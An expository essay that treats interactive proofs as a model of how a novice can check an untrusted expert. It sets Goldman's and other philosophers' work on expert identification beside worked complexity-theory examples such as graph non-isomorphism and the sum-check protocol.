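# Interactive proofs as a model of novices checking experts

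## The novice's problem and the basic terms

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted party about a claim, then accepts or rejects the claim. The checker picks some of the questions at random, so the verdict can be wrong, but in a well-designed procedure the chance of error is very small, and asking more questions makes it smaller. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff set out the idea in a 1989 paper. The idea belongs to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

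Outside computer science, people who know little about a field regularly have to decide whether to believe someone who claims to know a lot about it. Philosophers have their own literature on how they could do so with good reason. Some recent work applies the formal framework directly to people. For instance, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts a person in the place of the checker and a large language model (an AI system that produces text) in the place of the powerful party. How well this models a layperson facing an expert depends on what the layperson's difficulty is.

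### A patient and two doctors

Suppose a woman has had pain in her back and left leg for some months. A surgeon looks at her scan and advises an operation, saying the nerve will not recover without one. A second doctor looks at the same scan and tells her the pain will pass without surgery. Both sound sure, but they cannot both be right about the nerve. She cannot read the scan herself, and although she could in principle study medicine, she has to decide within a few weeks.

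The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard modern form in *Experts* (2001). His novices are people who lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they have to judge. He asks whether such people, "while remaining novices", can have good reason to find one expert more credible than a rival. This is a more modest goal than working out what is wrong with the patient's back, since she needs only a justified reason to lean towards one doctor.

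Goldman also defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, far more than most people do, and has the skill to apply them to new questions. Reputation alone does not meet this definition, so at this stage the patient's two "experts" are only two people who claim to be experts.

The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), in which Socrates and Critias consider whether temperance could be a "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is that includes no particular subject such as medicine or building. Socrates argues that a man with only this knowledge could not tell a real doctor from a pretender. To test a doctor, he says, one must find out whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right, and this requires knowledge of medicine. So only a doctor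 can test a doctor, much as craftsmen can judge others in their own craft.

The argument assumes that testing the doctor requires judging his medicine directly. If there is another way, the conclusion does not follow for laypeople in general. Goldman looks for one in evidence about the experts, and lists five kinds, from their performance in argument to their track records. John Hardwig, another philosopher, holds that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Interactive proofs offer a different way, in which the layperson asks questions about the claim itself and can check the answers. Unlike the questioner in Plato's example, the patient also has a second doctor, who disagrees with the first and may be able to point out his mistakes.

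Experts can judge one another much more easily. Goldman borrows the notion of "calibration" from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. In direct calibration, a scientist rates a colleague by comparing the colleague's statements with her own opinions on the subject. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists she has already rated this way. Both methods depend on her own opinions in the field. A third surgeon could read the patient's scan and see which of the two doctors had read it better, but the patient has no opinion about the scan, or none she would trust for this purpose.

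Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror can still learn whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. It is much less clear whether the novice can learn anything comparable about a surgeon's reasoning.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to assess them, either when the expert makes them or later. The surgeon's claim that pressure on this nerve rarely eases by itself is esoteric. His claim that he works at the hospital across the road is exoteric, because the patient can go there and check.

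A statement can be out of a novice's reach for two reasons. She may not understand its technical vocabulary, in which case Goldman calls the statement semantically esoteric. Or she may understand every word but have no way to tell whether it is true, in which case he calls it epistemically esoteric. "The nerve will not recover on its own" is an example of the second kind. A doctor can solve the first problem with a clear explanation, but not the second. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Even if both doctors agreed on what the scan shows, she could not tell whether it calls for surgery.

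A statement can move from one group to the other over time. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. It was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only guess, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe that day will know whether it is true. Similarly, the surgeon's prediction that his patient will walk without pain by June becomes exoteric in June. That is too late for her decision, but people may already have seen whether his predictions about earlier patients came true.

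Interactive proofs aim for a similar conversion without the wait. The powerful party makes a claim that the checker cannot assess, and the checker's questions reduce it to smaller claims that the checker can assess.

### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists make "can assess" precise by counting steps. They mostly study yes-or-no questions, called decision problems, such as "is this number prime?" Each decision problem is a family of questions, in this case one for every number, and theorists study how the number of steps grows as the question gets longer. Restricting the theory to yes-or-no questions loses little generality. Goldman imagines a patient who asks which of tens of thousands of medicines will help her. If the list had 65,536 medicines, someone who could reliably answer "is it in this half of the remaining list?" would find the right one in sixteen answers.

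A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the question's length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, or roughly 10,000 for hundred-digit numbers. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take more than 10³⁰ at the same length, which no computer will ever complete. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time method can answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, theorists treat polynomial time as the standard for whether a computation is feasible.

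Polynomial time is only a stand-in for a reasonable amount of work. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice, but he defends the convention because such cases have proved rare. The convention is also convenient because a polynomial-time method that calls on another polynomial-time method is still polynomial overall, so a checker who carries out a reasonable number of reasonable checks does a reasonable amount of work in total.

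NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time method can check. One example is whether a given sudoku has a solution. Someone who claims that it does can prove it by handing over the completed grid. The checker compares the grid with the printed digits, then looks for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, which takes three readings of each of the 81 cells. A person who knows nothing about solving sudokus can do this in a few minutes. Finding the solution is harder, because a puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 empty cells, which can be filled in more than 10⁴⁸ ways. Good solvers do far better than blind trial, but they still have to search.

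This is why checking can be easier than solving. The solver has to find one good candidate among many, and every empty cell multiplies their number, whereas the checker has only one candidate to look at. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some patience, but one multiplication confirms that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Not every problem has this gap. Euclid's method determines whether two numbers have a common factor in at most about five times as many steps as there are digits, so nobody needs an expert for that.

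Theorists have not proved that finding answers is harder than checking them. If P and NP were the same class, anyone who could check an answer quickly could in principle also find it quickly, which Aaronson compares to everyone who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one. He reports that nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that the classes differ. According to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), the question was still open on 28 November 2026. Five days earlier, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs of a related conjecture about algebraic formulas. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that those proofs do not settle P versus NP, and that there was as yet no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. However, three independent proof-checking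 programs had accepted Anthropic's proof, an example of simple checkers verifying something that was very hard to find.

NP guarantees a short proof only for "yes" answers. If an expert claims that a sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to show, and nobody knows a form of short proof that works for all such puzzles. The patient faces the same difficulty when a doctor tells her that no better treatment exists, because one better treatment would refute the claim but no single example can establish it.

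PSPACE is a larger class that contains questions of this harder kind. It consists of the yes-or-no questions that a method can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Aaronson's examples include perfect play in Reversi, Connect Four and Hex, on boards of any size. One could find out whether the first player can force a win at Hex by going through every possible game. This would take an astronomical amount of time but little memory, because one needs to store only the current game and a note of what has already been tried, and can reuse the space. An expert who says "the first player wins from here" has no short proof to offer either, because the claim is that the first player has a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that.

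Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is in PSPACE. Theorists believe the three classes are all different but have not proved it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to a human judge answering a question unaided, NP to the judge checking an answer that someone else supplies, and PSPACE to the judge deciding between two debaters who attack each other's answers. The paper presents this only as an analogy.

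### Prover and verifier

An interactive proof has a prover, who is knowledgeable but possibly dishonest, and a verifier, who is weak, asks the questions and decides. Aaronson calls them by their traditional names, Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard, and Arthur, a sceptical king. The prover stands for the expert and the verifier for the novice. A debate has two rival provers, called debaters, and the verifier is called the judge.

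For example, a dinner guest claims that two unlabelled bottles contain different wines, but the host cannot taste any difference. She tosses a coin in the kitchen to choose a bottle, pours a glass from it and asks the guest which bottle it came from. If the wines differ and he can taste the difference, he will always be right. If the wines are the same, the glass gives him no clue to the coin toss, so he will be right half the time, however clever he is. His chance of passing ten rounds by luck is then 1 in 1,024, and for twenty rounds it is about one in a million. The host must make sure that he cannot see into the kitchen, since the test depends on his not knowing which bottle she chose.

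The procedure has the two properties that any interactive proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. Soundness is more demanding because it covers every strategy a dishonest prover might use, including ones the verifier has never imagined. Neither property is useful without the other. For example, a patient who turned down every doctor would never be fooled by a charlatan, but she would also never get treatment.

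The number of questions the verifier needs depends on how likely each one is to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If she checks one of 200 requirements at random, she has only a 1 in 200 chance of catching a single conflict, compared with a 1 in 2 chance of catching the false claim about the wine.

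Two features of the model fit Goldman's problem well. After twenty rounds the host has reached a justified verdict but is still a novice, since she knows no more about wine than before and could not explain the difference to anyone. The verifier, like most patients, can also carry out small checks. The fit is looser on which checks count as small. Zhang and colleagues observe that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can still be hard for a person, who may easily compare two entries in a schedule but lose track of a long proof.

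The formal model idealizes the situation of the patient and her doctors in three ways. First, honest experts always play well. The main result of Irving and colleagues assumes optimal play, in which an honest debater never misses a reply that would win. Second, judges never make a mistake on any step. Zhang and colleagues note that the verifier in a classical interactive proof is an algorithm that executes every check correctly. Third, every claim is either true or false, although whether the patient should have the operation may depend partly on how much risk she is willing to take.

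## The view that novices must judge the source

A verifier in an interactive proof asks about the claim itself, but philosophers who write about Goldman's problem mostly advise the novice to judge the experts instead. In their view, the patient cannot settle the question about her nerve, so she should try to find out which of the two doctors is more likely to be right about such things.

They first argue that even if the patient could judge an argument's premises and how well they support the conclusion, she would still have to know whether some further fact undermines the argument. Suppose the surgeon points to a bulging disc next to the nerve. This sounds like a good reason to operate, but it would be a much weaker one if many people without pain had the same bulge. The patient does not know whether they do, and she would probably not think to ask.

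The novice also cannot rely on what she finds convincing. Thomas Grundmann writes in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive and false ones plausible. He also thinks that a layperson who has recognised an expert should set aside her own reasons on the subject, because the expert has considered more evidence and reasons better from it.

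### Blind reliance and Goldman's reply

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, took this line of thought furthest. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, reports Hardwig's observation that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but he had neither the time nor the ability to do it for all. He therefore called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind. In a 1991 paper, he at first called trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman points out, dropped the qualification.

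Hardwig thought that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts. A patient who believes a competent doctor can come to know that she needs an operation, but she lacks a good reason for having believed this doctor and not the other one. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes this as luck, since she has knowledge because she happened to trust the right person.

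Goldman replies that a novice may lack the expert's reasons for believing the conclusion but still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones, or better ones than the rival. He gives an example in which evidence about a speaker makes a large difference to a listener who has no evidence about the subject. Someone sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while a bystander describes the make and colour of the passing cars. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions. If he opens his eyes and sees that the bystander is wearing a blindfold, he loses that reason, even before he looks at any cars.

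Some philosophers think that a listener doesn't need such evidence. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes a way for trust itself to ground justification and knowledge. Even if Burge or Kappel is right about a single speaker, the patient cannot believe both doctors when they contradict each other, so she needs some evidence that favours one of them. Besides the experts' performance in argument, Goldman lists four sources of this evidence: the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

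### Counting heads

The patient could ask more doctors and go with the majority. Whether this is a good idea depends on how the doctors came to agree, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why.

Let H be the claim that she needs the operation. When surgeon X endorses H, she should multiply her odds on H by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable his endorsement is if H is true than if it is false:

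P(X endorses H | H) / P(X endorses H | not H)

If a second surgeon, Y, agrees with X, she should multiply again, this time by

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and not H)

Suppose Y is a slavish follower of X, as a disciple might be of a guru. Y then endorses whatever X endorses, whether or not it is true, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X 80% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which do not become more credible when more people repeat them if they all heard the rumour from the same source and none of them checked it.

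Whether the surgeons judged independently can make a very large difference. Suppose each surgeon gives the right answer two times out of three, and the patient starts out undecided. One endorsement moves her odds in favor of the operation to 2 to 1. Ten endorsements from surgeons who judged independently move them to 1,024 to 1, but if nine of the ten just repeat the first, the odds remain 2 to 1. Three independent surgeons who advise against the operation would then outweigh all ten, because their combined advice gives odds of 8 to 1 against it.

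So a patient who wants to count heads must have some reason to think the doctors would not all have made the same mistake. Goldman describes two conditions that can supply one. Y may form his opinion independently of X, for example by reading the scan before he sees X's report. Or he may listen to X's reasons, look for objections X overlooked, and agree only after answering them. Goldman thinks novices may often presume that scientists meet one of these conditions, because scientists habitually criticise one another, and that a near-unanimous field therefore deserves weight. When opinion is more evenly divided, he thinks the novice often has no sound basis for following the larger group.

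In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2007) argues that the "non-independence principle" behind this argument is not true in general, that the formal proof of it makes an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and rumour examples do not make it plausible either. He gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. One reason to think that followers can add evidence is that people choose whom to follow. If Y follows X because he has seen X be right many times, the patient can learn something new about X from the fact that Y follows him. Goldman's calculation leaves this out, because it takes X's reliability as already fixed. But Coady also finds some truth in the principle, which he illustrates with the economics of information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and it becomes sensible for each to copy those who went before, so a long line of people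 may be relying on the judgement of the first two or three.

Even a perfect method of counting opinions does not settle whose opinions to count. Grundmann says that agreement is a sign of truth only among experts, so a layperson who uses it to identify experts is reasoning in a circle. To avoid this, he would treat membership of the scientific community as a first, defeasible sign of expertise, since science at its best selects members by training, open competition and criticism. The patient would then look for consensus within that community.

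### Credentials and interests

Goldman regards a credential as a special case of agreement. Examiners certify a trainee once she has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that they themselves consider fundamental. A diploma is therefore as reliable as the examiners' judgement.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. She argued in 2011 that ordinary citizens can tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. As Levy reports, she thinks citizens can rank experts, from holders of a first degree up through doctorates to active researchers and winners of major grants and awards, and can find most of this information with a simple web search. She also lists signs of dishonesty and irresponsibility, such as cherry-picking data, avoiding peer review, and "dialogic irrationality", or repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. Her test case is climate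 change. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023), she thinks anyone with internet access and basic research skills can find out that those who deny human-caused warming evade peer review and keep repeating refuted claims. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo object that work in Goldman's tradition assumes competent and unbiased novices. They cite evidence that people assess messages roughly as Goldman recommends, but that whole groups systematically depart from his recommendations.

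A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This gap gives a novice a reason to ask who paid for a study, though it does not by itself show that the companies' researchers were wrong, because companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising. Checking for interests is no use if everyone in a field has the same ones. If a patient suspects that surgeons in general are too fond of operating, asking five more surgeons will not help her.

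Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, believes that this situation is the normal one. He looks at cases in which both sides know that one of them is the expert, and the expert's interests differ enough from the novice's to give her some reason for doubt. Mechanics, lawyers, politicians and doctors all fit the description. He distinguishes four questions that a novice may need to answer:

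- Is this person an expert in the field?
- Is she more of an expert than her rival?
- Does she believe that what she is saying is the truest thing she can say?
- Is this particular statement likely to be true?

Genuine credentials help with the first two questions but very little with the third. Disclosing an interest adds little when the novice already knows about it. For example, everyone knows that a mechanic earns money from repairs.

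Guerrero concludes that in such settings an expert's bare statement does not give the novice knowledge, even if the statement is true and the expert knows it. He relies on a "safety" condition, under which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. A patient may believe an honest surgeon, but she could easily have met a less honest one, and she would have believed him too.

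Guerrero proposes two institutional remedies. The first is to give the expert a stake in the outcome. As he tells it, the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000 were on a flight when the new year began. This works only if outsiders can see whether the expert succeeded, in which case the novice hardly needs to trust anyone. The second is a public Database of Experts that would record credentials, past successes and lapses of integrity. Courts and journalists could draw experts from it at random, so that nobody could choose witnesses for their opinions. Guerrero admits that someone neutral would have to run the database and that it would be difficult to fund without corrupting it.

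### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the novice's best evidence, because the expert's predictions can become exoteric, meaning that novices can check them, in time. Novices who can verify a few experts this way also have some reason to trust the people those experts trained and the colleagues they recommend. But Goldman grants that novices rarely have access to an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot collect one for each expert witness.

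A track record can also be hard to interpret. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces a customer's brake pads. The new pads work well, which shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, many of a surgeon's patients may recover after his operations, but some would have recovered without them. Grundmann adds that several disciplines, including history, mathematics and philosophy, do not make predictions of the required kind.

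Economic theorists have studied a formal version of the question, in which everyone can see the outcomes. Each day, for a fixed number of days, a forecaster states the probability that it will rain the next day. A tester has announced beforehand a rule that passes or fails him based on his forecasts and the weather. To be fair to real experts, the rule must give anyone who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Can such a rule also screen out a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather?

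It cannot if the forecaster may choose his forecasts at random. We can see why by imagining a game in which an opponent chooses the weather for the whole period, the forecaster chooses a plan of forecasts, and the forecaster wins if he passes the test.

1. Suppose the opponent chooses at random and the forecaster knows with what probabilities. He can announce exactly these probabilities, and because the test is fair to people who know the truth, he wins at least 95% of the time.
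2. So no method of choosing the weather can hold him below 95%, if he knows the method.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference in such a game which player has to reveal his method first.
4. The forecaster therefore has a way of choosing plans at random that wins at least 95% of the time, or as close to it as he likes, against every possible sequence of weather.

In the vocabulary of interactive proofs, a test that is complete in this sense is not sound at all. The proof assumes that the number of days is finite, that the forecaster knows the rule in advance and has unlimited computing power, and that the weather does not depend on which plan he draws. It also assumes that the test must be fair to experts on every possible process, including very erratic ones. Without this demand, the result no longer follows. An astronomer claims to know almost for certain when eclipses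 will happen, so a tester can require her to be right every time. Someone who only guesses will then do no better than the dinner guest who cannot taste any difference between the wines. This is why the result does not undermine Goldman's eclipse example. But if a doctor says that seven in ten such patients recover, a test that required certainty of him would fail the honest expert too.

Comparing two forecasters works much better. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, then compares the two products. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the chance that the other ends up with a product at least 20 times as large is at most 1 in 20, whatever method the other uses. To see why, take all the weather sequences to which the ignorant forecaster gives at least 20 times their true probability. His probabilities for them add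 up to at most 1, so their true probabilities add up to at most 1/20.

The ratio between the two products also grows quickly when the forecasts differ. If the true chance of rain is 90% on some days and 10% on others, the informed forecaster gives those figures, while the ignorant one says 50% every day. If the likelier weather then comes on eighteen of twenty days, the informed forecaster's product is more than 1,500 times as large. If the forecasts are nearly the same, the comparison may not show which forecaster is informed, but then the ignorant one is nearly right as well. The comparison requires that one of the two knows the probabilities. If neither does, it identifies the less bad one but does not show that both are ignorant.

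Limits on computing power also help the tester. The minimax theorem guarantees that the ignorant forecaster has a winning method, but not that he can find it, and the number of possible weather sequences doubles with every extra day. The tester can design a fair test that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass in practice. Suppose the data consist of a large number that is the product of two primes, followed by a second number that appears digit by digit. The forecaster sees the product and gives probabilities for each next digit. He fails only if the second number is the smaller prime factor and his forecasts gave it a combined probability below 1 in 20. Someone who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because an event to which she gives so low a probability happens less than 1 time in 20. An ignorant forecaster with unlimited computing power would factor the product and always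 pass. If one with limited power could pass reliably, he could find the factor about once in twenty attempts by drawing digits at random from his own forecasts. That would be a fast method of factoring large numbers, and nobody knows of one for ordinary computers. The tester needs only a multiplication to check the factor. This result rests on the unproved assumption that factoring is hard, and medical data contain no such puzzles, so it shows only that a fraud's limited powers can matter.

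### Levy's case for giving up the problem

Levy accepts that agreement, credentials, interests and track records are the right things to look at. But he denies that novices can use them to decide whom to trust when they really don't know, because applying each one takes expertise.

Agreement among experts counts only if it is independent enough, but scientists rightly rely on each other. Some papers have hundreds of authors, none of whom could replicate the whole. To assess the claim that climate scientists agree because of "groupthink", an outsider would have to know how much deference is healthy in that field, which only people in the field can know. People on both sides have credentials and interests. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the industry-backed campaigns that cast doubt on mainstream science, and climate scientists need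 grants and want prestige. Experts also still dispute past outcomes. One study attributes more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the recession that began in 2008, while others find that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession.

Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in a field other than her own. If trespassers are unreliable, a novice who judges the structure of a field will be at least as unreliable. In his view, people use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities trusts people with university degrees, and someone who trusts other institutions trusts people with credentials from those. Both check credentials, and one of them ends up badly wrong. Levy would therefore make reliable sources easier to recognise by changing novices' surroundings, rather than look for advice to give novices. Societies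 did something similar for trade when buyers could no longer know every seller personally.

His argument applies best to long-running public disputes in which one side has paid for imitations of expertise. As he says, if the evidence were easy to read, the dispute would usually be over. He accepts that a driver can learn something from two mechanics' repair records. The patient's choice falls between these cases. She can find out whether the second doctor looked at the scan before he read the surgeon's report, and she doesn't need to be a neurologist to understand why the order matters. But she still has to trust somebody's answer.

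These philosophers broadly agree that hearing the arguments cannot by itself give a novice good grounds for believing the conclusion. Goldman says only that this is very hard, and he allows that a speaker's dialectical superiority can be evidence of expertise. Levy and Guerrero deny this, because training can teach a person to respond smoothly to every objection whether or not he has a real answer. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, since the chooser can build on whatever the experts agree about, but he still thinks it takes far more than a novice has. On this view, a patient who listens to both doctors for an hour may learn a little about the doctors, but she will be no better able to tell whether her nerve will recover.

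## The view that questions can expose a false claim

Complexity theorists have found a large class of claims that a novice can test, even with a single expert she does not trust at all. She asks him questions he cannot foresee, chosen so that a false claim almost always leads to an answer she can see is wrong. Philosophers in Goldman's tradition instead tell the novice to judge the expert, because they think she cannot test what he says.

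The idea appeared in two forms in the 1980s. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, started from the kind of proof behind NP, in which the prover hands over a text and the verifier reads it. They let the verifier talk with the prover and toss coins, keeping the results secret. László Babai independently proposed "Arthur-Merlin games", in which the prover sees every toss. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that both kinds of procedure work for exactly the same problems, even though seeing the tosses would seem to help a dishonest prover.

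### The definition and its error bounds

In the formal definition, the verifier V is a polynomial-time method that may toss coins. The prover P is any rule for answering her, including rules that no computer could carry out in practice. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, say that P and V form an interactive proof system for a decision problem if two conditions hold for every input x:

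- Completeness: if the right answer for x is "yes", V accepts x with probability at least 2/3 when she talks with P.
- Soundness: if the right answer is "no", V accepts x with probability at most 1/3, whichever prover she talks with.

The class IP contains all decision problems that have an interactive proof system. An ordinary NP proof is the special case in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier uses no randomness.

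A one in three chance of error is too high for a decision about surgery, but the verifier can repeat the whole procedure and go with the majority verdict. After 250 runs, the chance that the majority is wrong is below one in a million, whether the claim is true or false. Goldwasser and colleagues stress how little the verifier has to take on trust. She does not need to know anything about how the prover works, as long as her own coin tosses are random.

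### Telling two graphs apart

The best-known example, from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Six people who each have exactly two friends in their group could form one ring of six or two separate triangles. Both graphs have six points and six lines, but they are not isomorphic, because only in the ring can one follow the lines from any person to any other.

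Anyone can see this with six points, but it may be very hard with thousands. As with a sudoku, theorists know a general form of short proof for only one of the two possible claims. Someone who says that the graphs are isomorphic can prove it by giving the relabelling. A novice who tried every relabelling of only 20 points would have to check more than 2 × 10¹⁸.

Instead, she can question the person who makes the claim:

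1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. He tells her which graph she started from.
4. If he is wrong, she rejects his claim. If he is right, she starts again with a new toss, and accepts after 20 correct answers.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, an all-powerful prover can always tell which one was relabelled. If they are isomorphic, random relabelling is equally likely to produce any given copy from either graph. The copy then contains no information about the coin toss, so a lying prover passes each round with probability 1/2 and all of 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576. The dinner host's test of the two wines had the same structure.

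Goldwasser and colleagues use questions to test a claim about remainders. The claim is that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. The verifier sends the prover a list of numbers, each chosen by coin toss to be either a random square or a random square multiplied by y, and the prover has to say which are which. If y is itself a square, the two kinds look alike and the prover can only guess.

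These tests work because the claim is that two things differ, and that difference is all they establish. Suppose a patient shuffled two scans and a radiologist always told them apart. She would know that the scans differ in some way he can see, but not which one shows a damaged nerve, or whether either does.

### Checking a sum with one calculation

Lund and colleagues found a way to check a different kind of claim, about the total of a sum too long for the verifier to add up. The method is easiest to follow in a simplified form called the sum-check protocol.

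For example, a prover might claim that the values of g(x, y) = x + y + xy add up to 5 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The claim is true, since g(0,0) = 0, g(1,0) = 1, g(0,1) = 1 and g(1,1) = 3. Both parties calculate modulo 101, replacing every number by its remainder on division by 101, so 121 becomes 20. The verifier could easily add four numbers here, but suppose she is willing to calculate g only once.

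An honest prover and the verifier proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up the two values of y but leaves x open. He sends the result, g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 3x + 1.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 4 = 5, which agrees with his claim.
3. She picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 40. The formula 3x + 1 then gives 121, or 20. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(40,0) + g(40,1) = 20.
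4. He sends g(40, y) = 40 + 41y.
5. She puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 40 + 81 = 121, or 20, which agrees again.
6. She picks a random number for y, say 7. His formula gives 40 + 287 = 327, or 24. She now calculates g(40,7) = 40 + 7 + 280 = 327 herself, also gets 24, and accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 6. He cannot send the true formula, 3x + 1, because the verifier would add its values at 0 and 1 and get 5. He needs another linear formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 4x + 1. The two formulas agree only at x = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover is safe, because he then has to defend a true claim. If she picks any other number, he has to defend another false claim. At 40, for example, his formula gives 60 modulo 101, but the true value is 20.

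In the next round, the expert needs a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 60 modulo 101. He can send 40 + 81y, which agrees with the true formula, 40 + 41y, only at y = 0. If the novice picks y = 7, his formula gives 607, which is 1 modulo 101. She calculates g(40, 7), gets 24, and rejects his claim.

The liar had two chances to escape, each with a probability of 1/101, so his chance of escaping was at most 2/101, or just under 2%. The same bound holds for any other lie, because the verifier accepts only formulas of the form a + bx, which describe straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. More generally, Lund and colleagues prove that two different polynomials of degree r agree on at most r points when the modulus is prime.

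The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. With 40 variables the sum has more than a trillion terms, but the protocol takes 40 rounds and the verifier still calculates g only once. If each variable occurs in g only to the first power and the modulus is a prime above four billion, a liar's chance of success is below one in 100 million.

The original sum has no term for x = 40, but the protocol would be nearly useless if the verifier couldn't pick such values. If she picked only 0 or 1, a lying prover could send formulas that are right at one of the two and wrong at the other. She would catch him only if she picked the value where his formula was wrong in all 40 rounds, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion. When she picks from billions of values, his formula is wrong at almost all of them, even if he is wrong about only one term in a trillion.

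### From sums to PSPACE

Sums matter because theorists can express logical claims as sums. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not both a and b" becomes 1 − ab, which is 0 only when a and b are both 1. Multiplying such expressions gives 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Sum-check lets an expert prove that a sudoku has no solution. One can describe a completed grid by 729 statements of the form "this cell contains this digit", each true or false. The rules of sudoku amount to a little over 10,000 simple conditions, such as "these two cells in the same row do not both contain 7". If each condition counts as 1 when met and 0 when broken, their product is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Adding up this product over all 2⁷²⁹ ways of assigning true and false gives the number of solutions. The expert claims that this total is 0, and sum-check takes 729 rounds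 to test the claim. The arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than the number of possible sudoku grids, so that no nonzero total can become 0. With a prime that large, a lying expert has less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of passing the test.

Lund and colleagues worked with a quantity called the permanent. Given equal numbers of boys and girls and a list of who would dance with whom, it counts the ways of pairing everyone off. One can calculate the permanent for ten couples from ten permanents for nine couples each, but each of those depends on smaller permanents in turn, and a verifier who followed up every one would soon have millions of claims to check. Lund and colleagues avoided this by merging claims. The verifier takes two claims about permanents of the same size, asks the prover for a polynomial that covers both, and picks a random point on it. The polynomial's value there becomes the new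 claim to check. If either original claim was false, the new one almost certainly is too. For ten couples, a lying prover succeeds with a probability below 1 in 3,600.

Before this result, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could do little more than ordinary short proofs, and in particular could not show that a problem has no solution. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a university course, dates Lund and colleagues' result to 13 December 1989. By 26 December, Adi Shamir had extended it to all of PSPACE.

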